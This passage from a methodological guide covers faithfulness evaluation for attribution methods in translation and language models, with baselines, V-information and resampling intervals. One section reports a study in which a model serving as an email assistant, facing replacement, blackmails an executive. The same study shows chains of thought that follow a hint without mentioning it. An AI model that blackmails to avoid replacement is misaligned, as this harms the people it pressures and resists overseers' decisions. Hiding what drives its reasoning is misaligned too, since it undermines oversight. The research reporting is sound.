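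Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only classification and left translation to future work. In the Dutch example, deleting "her" produces "The teacher loses job", which is ungrammatical. Replacing it with "his" gives a normal sentence, and the evaluator can check whether the probability of *zijn* ("his") rises above 0.65. If it hardly changes, the pronoun in the source had little effect on the mistake. This is a narrower test, however, because it compares "her" with "his" and not with the absence of a pronoun. Even with a fluent replacement, forced scoring still uses the old prefix, which came from the unchanged input.

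### How many words a method keeps

Another weakness of the gap that Rezaee and colleagues report is that, by definition, it depends on how much of the prompt a method marks. If a method marks the entire prompt, the sufficiency test keeps everything and the comprehensiveness test removes everything. Under their rescaled log-likelihood, the method would score 1 and 0, a perfect gap, without explaining anything. A random selection of half the sentences should have a gap of zero on average, since the kept and deleted halves are interchangeable. The negative gaps for random selection in their table are therefore to be expected if it marks only a few sentences.

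Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar bias in soft perturbation, a method that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 to make the inputs less unnatural. It treats a word's importance score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word. The evaluator zeroes the other words' embeddings at random and measures the distance $\Delta$ between the old and new next-word distributions. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance when every embedding is zero, then

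$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}$$

The expected number of kept words is the sum of the scores, so a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text and disturbs the prediction less. On film reviews with Llama, Huang and Chan measured:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
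| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every method except Huang and Chan's own, Grad-ELLM, but random scores and Grad-ELLM both kept at least three times as many words as the other methods. The matching comprehensiveness score, which removes words with probability $s_i$, is less affected by the number of words selected in this example. Random scores removed four times as many words as DeepLIFT but got 0.005, slightly below DeepLIFT's 0.006.

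Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each method and input so that the average is a fixed $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. All methods then keep the same expected number of words, and the order of the words within each method stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. On the same film reviews, random scores dropped to last place for sufficiency with both Llama and Mistral, and value zeroing, which had been last, came first for one model and second for the other. Li and colleagues' proxy metric never had this bias, because it gives every method the same number of words, $k$.

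Some results are still hard to interpret after the correction. On average over five datasets, random scores still beat at least two of the real methods on corrected comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan saw an advantage over random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They can't tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

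### Inserted and resampled reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether a sentence in it matters, researchers edit the text and let the model continue from the edited version. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Thought Branches* whether it matters where the new sentence comes from.

In Macar and colleagues' main scenario, the model is a company's email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some chains of thought lead to blackmail. A second scenario can lead to whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concerns, at the five most influential positions in each chain. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's chains in other runs. For the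 alternative, resampling, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence at each position and kept those with the intended meaning.

Inserted sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. Macar and colleagues also classified the text immediately around each new sentence:

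| Scenario | Effect of the sentence | From other models | Handwritten | Same model, other run | Resampled at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | None | 26.1% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail | Acknowledged | 9.7% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail | Plan changes | 64.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | None | 25.7% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing | Acknowledged | 3.8% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
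| Whistleblowing | Plan changes | 70.5% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences at most about half as often as the others. But in the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often, at 67.4% compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the others. The difference was larger in the final decisions, perhaps because the model later overrides a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning.

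This resembles the mismatch between human and model prefixes in translation. In both cases, the model's behaviour looks different depending on whether it would have written the prefix itself. Sentences that the same model wrote in other runs did no better than handwritten ones, so authorship alone does not explain the difference. A language model's continuation depends on the preceding text, whoever wrote it, so the relevant property must be how well the sentence fits its context.

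Teacher forcing differs from inserting a sentence in two important ways. A reference translation is coherent throughout, and translation models train on such prefixes, whereas an inserted sentence interrupts the model's own reasoning. A teacher-forced fidelity score also concerns only the next word, while Macar and colleagues let the model finish and recorded its decision, which gave it time to recover. Their result therefore doesn't predict how much a fidelity score will change between decoding conditions.

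Recovery also complicates deletion, because when an evaluator removes a sentence and the model continues, the same idea may return a few lines later and make the deletion seem to have had no effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer returned. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Fully removing planning sentences had larger effects, which a single round of resampling had not shown.

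In another experiment, the prefix preserved information that the researchers had removed from the input. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, supplied the first part of the chain as a prefix, and had the model continue it 100 times. Longer prefixes usually led the model to give the hinted answer more often. In forced scoring, too, the old output may keep later words probable after the evaluator has deleted their source from the input, as "Sadiq" does for "Khan".

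## A procedure for choosing, checking and reporting the condition

A fidelity score can change between conditions because the labels became easier to predict, the proxy was given data unlike its training data, the model used its input differently, or the explanations became better or worse. The steps below help separate these causes. They assume a metric that trains a proxy, but most also apply to perturbation tests.

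1. State the question: how the model behaves in use, how it behaves on reference text, or which words help to predict a reference.
2. Choose the prefix, the explained token and the scored label to suit that question.
3. Train the proxy on data from the same condition.
4. Add baselines that receive no words, random words and the full input.
5. Test every proxy in every condition and arrange the results in a grid.
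6. Compare methods by differences in log loss and by rank correlation, with intervals from resampling whole sentences.
7. Report positions where the model and the reference agree separately from positions where they differ.

### Matching the condition to the question

The free-running condition is the right one for studying how a translation system behaves in use, because users normally receive text that the model wrote from start to finish. Interactive translation is an exception, because a human translator types the beginning of a sentence and the model suggests the next word, which makes the teacher-forced condition the realistic one. Teacher forcing also suits comparisons of several translation models, because they all receive the same prefixes.

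An evaluator who chooses the gold-reference condition learns more about translation than about the model. The evaluator should explain the reference word as well as score the proxy on it. Otherwise the proxy may have to predict "comply" from words the method selected to explain "abide".

It would be convenient if one condition could stand in for another. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a bound on the error this can cause. The paper is about auditing AI systems for bad behaviour, but the bound applies to any loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$:

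$$|R_{\text{own}} - R_{\text{fixed}}| \leq 2 L_{\max} \, \mathrm{TV}$$

$R_{\text{own}}$ is the average loss on text that the model generates, and $R_{\text{fixed}}$ is the average loss on a fixed set of texts for the same inputs. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text. A model and a human translator rarely produce the same sentence, so TV is probably close to 1. The bound then permits almost any difference between the two average losses, and it doesn't apply to log loss, which has no maximum, so the evaluator has to measure both conditions.

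### Training data and baselines

To train a free-running proxy, the evaluator translates the proxy's training sentences with the explained model, then explains each word of the output. It is better if the explained model did not train on these sentences, because it may reproduce its own training references unusually closely. The proxy would then learn from data in which the model's output matches the reference more often than it does at test time.

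The no-words baseline is a proxy that receives a placeholder instead of selected words. It can do no better than predict each label according to its overall frequency, so the evaluator can compute this baseline by counting labels in the training data and reserving a small probability for words that never occurred. The random-words baseline receives $k$ random words from each side and measures how much any few words reveal about the output. The full-input baseline receives the entire context and measures how well the proxy's architecture can imitate the explained model. None of these baselines detects an explanation that leaks the label. Detecting that requires a separate control, such as maps from the wrong model.

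### Predictive V-information

The theory behind the no-words baseline comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Shannon's measure of information ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, but a reader without the key can hardly use it. Predictive V-information counts only what a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, can use. For selected words $W$ and scored label $Y$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss in the family:

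$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[W](Y)\right]$$

The V-information is the reduction in loss that the words bring:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(W \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid W)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means no words. The first term is the loss of the no-words baseline. Li and colleagues' metric estimates the second term, with their three proxies as the family. Both terms usually fall when labels become more common, and the subtraction removes the part of the fall that occurs without any selected words.

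V-information is never negative, and it is zero if the words are independent of the label. This requires the family to contain models that ignore their input, so that extra words can't force a worse prediction. Neural proxies can usually ignore their input by setting some weights to zero.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-information by training two models, one with the input and one without. They point out that the training and test data must come from the same distribution. So in a grid of training and test conditions, only the matched cells estimate V-information. In the other cells, the difference from the baseline shows how well a proxy transfers, and it can be negative.

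The no-words baseline only allows for how common the labels are. In repetitive output, a method that selects the previous word will still have a large gain. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a remedy from research on what a network's internal representations contain. They train one model on a baseline $B$ and another on $B$ together with the representation they want to test. With selected words in place of the representation, the comparison is

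$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, W)$$

If $B$ is the previous word, the result measures what the selected words add to it. Subtracting the loss with $W$ from the loss with $B$ would not measure this, because $W$ might contain useful information that $B$ lacks and still give worse predictions overall. *REV* (2022) already uses a conditional measure of this kind to penalise plain-language explanations that predict the label but add no new information to justify it.

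### A worked grid

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are average losses in nats for two explanation methods, A and B, and for the three baselines.

| Proxy trained on | Words it receives | Teacher-forced test | Free-running test | Gold-reference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced data | None | 5.20 | 4.90 | 5.60 |
| | Random | 4.50 | 4.15 | 5.00 |
| | Method A | 2.40 | 2.10 | 3.60 |
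| | Method B | 2.70 | 2.25 | 3.80 |
| | Full input | 0.60 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| Free-running data | None | 5.30 | 4.80 | 5.75 |
| | Random | 4.65 | 4.05 | 5.15 |
| | Method A | 2.55 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| | Method B | 2.90 | 2.05 | 4.00 |
| | Full input | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

With matched training, method A's loss is lower in free running only because the labels are easier. Its loss falls from 2.40 to 2.00 (perplexity from 11.0 to 7.4), and the no-words loss falls by the same amount, from 5.20 to 4.80. A's gain over that baseline is therefore 2.80 nats in both conditions.

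Method B's loss falls by 0.65, from 2.70 to 2.05. Easier labels account for 0.40 of this. Subtracting that leaves 0.25, which is the rise in B's gain from 2.50 to 2.75. The words that B selects therefore carry more usable information about the free-running output. That doesn't make B more faithful, since the model may rely on fewer words after its own prefix.

Proxies trained only on teacher-forced data, like those of Li and colleagues, would lead to the same conclusion about A but understate the change in B. B's gain would rise by only 0.15, because its proxy would be applied to data unlike its training data.

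Subtracting the baseline never changes the order of the methods within a test, because the same number is subtracted from every score. A beats B by 0.30 nats under matched teacher forcing and by 0.05 in matched free running, with or without subtraction. The baseline matters when an evaluator compares scores across conditions.

### When subtraction overcorrects

Easier labels also leave less room for improvement, which is the problem Mayne and colleagues' correction addresses. A perfect selection would have zero loss in both conditions, but its gain would fall from 5.20 to 4.80 nats in free running. For log loss, the evaluator can divide each gain by the gain from the full input. With matched training, the full input lowers the loss by 4.60 nats in both conditions (5.20 − 0.60 and 4.80 − 0.20). A achieves 61% of that in each, while B goes from 54% to 60%, so the verdicts don't change. If the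 full-input loss in free running had been 0.60 instead of 0.20, A's share would have risen to 67%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found a case where subtracting a baseline is misleading on its own. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested how well their internal states predicted a statistic needed for the task. When the data changed, the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the largest gain available also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share achieved stayed at about 95%. The drop in gain alone would have wrongly suggested that the internal states had become less informative. Calculating the share requires a good estimate of the largest gain available, because if the full-input model is too weak, that estimate is too low and every share looks too high.

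Perturbation tests need a similar correction. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The evaluator removes the inputs in order of their true importance and averages the drop in output over the four steps. Both explanations are perfect, but the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90 because the second relies on fewer inputs. A translation model's score could rise for the same reason when the evaluator switches to free running, if the model relies on fewer source words after its own prefix.

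Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the worst and best that any ordering of the inputs could achieve. On five text-classification datasets, rescaling often changed which classifier had the more faithful explanations, with rank correlations between old and new scores as low as 0.25. The ranking of explanation methods within one classifier changed much less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. Finding these limits takes many more runs of the model, about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. An evaluator who only wants to rank methods for one model in one condition can probably skip the rescaling.

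### Intervals and rank correlations

Words from one sentence share a prefix and a topic, so their losses are not independent. Treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents a library for comparing language-model evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent either.

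To estimate the uncertainty in fidelity scores, the evaluator draws source sentences at random with replacement, keeps all the words of each, and recomputes every loss on the same draw. The evaluator should keep both the reference and the model's translation with each drawn sentence, so that comparisons across conditions use the same sources. Repeating the draw a thousand times gives a confidence interval for any difference between methods or conditions.

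*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences because using the same sentences for both methods makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the free-running test in the invented grid has 2,000 equally weighted sentences. Each method's loss has a standard deviation of 0.9 across sentences, and the correlation between the two methods' losses is 0.8. The 95% interval for A's lead of 0.05 nats is then 0.025 to 0.075. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to −0.006 to 0.106, which includes zero.

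Resampling sentences doesn't capture how much results vary between training runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test that compares two samples of the same model, where any difference must be noise. The equivalent here is to train each proxy twice from different random starting weights. If two proxies for method A differ by 0.05 nats, A's lead over B means little. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) combines pairing and averaging in the same way for language-model tests, and finds that this can detect differences several times smaller.

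Rank correlations measure how similarly two conditions order the explanation methods, but they are coarse when there are few methods. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time. If two rankings are identical, swapping two neighbours in one of them lowers Kendall's rank correlation from 1 to 0.67. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) computes intervals for correlations by resampling the inputs, the systems under test, or both. In a fidelity test, the systems are the explanation methods. Resampling only sentences shows whether these particular methods would rank the same way on new text. A claim about explanation methods in general requires resampling the methods too, and adding text does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of methods. In *Re-Examining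 System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a larger test set narrowed the intervals by 14% and 12% when both inputs and systems were resampled, but by only 1% and 6% when systems alone were resampled.

### Where the model and the reference differ

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define V-information for a single example, as the log-probability of its label with the input minus the log-probability without the input. Averaging this over a group of positions shows where a gain comes from. The table takes method A's results from the first row group of the grid and splits them, assuming that the model and the reference differ at 35% of positions. These numbers are also invented.

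| Positions | Scored label | No-words loss | Method A loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (65%) | Both words are the same | 4.85 | 1.70 | 3.15 |
| Differ (35%) | Model's word | 5.85 | 3.70 | 2.15 |
| Differ (35%) | Reference word | 6.99 | 7.13 | −0.14 |

A gains 2.00 nats overall on the gold-reference test, all of it from positions where the labels are the same as under teacher forcing. At the other positions, the selected words make the reference word slightly harder to predict than it would be from its frequency alone. A reader who saw only the overall gain might conclude that A's explanations help to predict human translations in general.

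In free running, the split by position is no longer meaningful once the two texts diverge. The evaluator can instead separate the words up to and including the first difference from those after it. With greedy decoding and the same proxy, only the later words can make the free-running score differ from the teacher-forced score.

The share of positions that differ takes almost no computation, and published scores are hard to interpret without it. Evaluators should report it along with the prefix, the explained token, the scored label, the decoding method, the number of selected words and the baseline losses.

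### Symptoms and their causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| All methods shift by the same amount, and so does the no-words baseline | The labels are more common or rarer | Subtract the baseline. The shift should disappear |
| All methods shift by the same amount, but the baseline hardly moves | The proxies trained in a different condition | Retrain them in the test condition. The shift should disappear |
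| Only strong methods get worse | The labels contradict the model's choices | Split the positions. The loss should rise only where the model and the reference differ |
| Only strong methods get better | The model relies on fewer words | Select more words. The difference between conditions should shrink |
| Rankings change, but attention's selections stay the same | The explained token has changed | Hold the explained token fixed. The old ranking should return |
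| Rankings change among methods with close scores | Noise | Check the paired intervals and retrain with new starting weights |

More than one cause can contribute. In Li and colleagues' gold-reference test, all four methods got worse, but the weakest got worse by the least. This is consistent with contradictory labels being the main cause and rarer labels contributing somewhat. In perturbation tests, changing from forced scoring to regeneration can also change how the methods rank.

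### Cost and subsampling

Computing the explanations usually takes longer than training the proxies. For 167,000 sentences of 25 words, a gradient method has to compute about 4 million gradients. For prediction difference, a sentence with 25 words on each side needs only 50 runs, one for each removed word, because a Transformer can score every position of a fixed output text in one run. Removing the words separately for each prediction would take 925 runs. The faster method also works for free-running text, once the model has finished generating it.

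The gold-reference column needs almost no extra computation if the evaluator explains the model's top prediction, because the explanations are the same as the teacher-forced ones. If the evaluator explains the reference word, only the positions where it differs from the top prediction need new explanations. Computing time can still limit which methods are compared. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out LIME and similar methods because computing their maps for the whole dataset would have taken too long.

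Training on a sample raises the proxies' losses but barely affects the no-words baseline, which only needs word frequencies, so the measured gains are too small. The shortfall is probably largest for methods whose selections rarely repeat, since their proxies need more examples. Li and colleagues found the same ranking at every sample size they tried, but an evaluator with a new method or condition should also train on half the sample and check whether the gaps between methods change.

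The best way to sample the test set depends on the explanation method. If each sentence contributes $m$ words and the correlation between their losses is $\rho$, the variance of the average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the variance for independent words. With 25 words per sentence and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 3.4, so an average over 100,000 words from 4,000 sentences is about as precise as one over 29,000 independent words. Gradient methods need a separate computation for each word, so it is more efficient to explain a few words from each of many sentences. Prediction difference explains all the words of a sentence in the same runs, which favours using whole sentences.

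The sample should be random. Nourbakhsh and colleagues dropped German–English and French–English pairs in which one side was more than 1.7 times as long as the other. Applying such a filter to the model's own translations would remove many of the loops and premature endings, which are among the cases where free-running scores are most likely to differ from teacher-forced ones.
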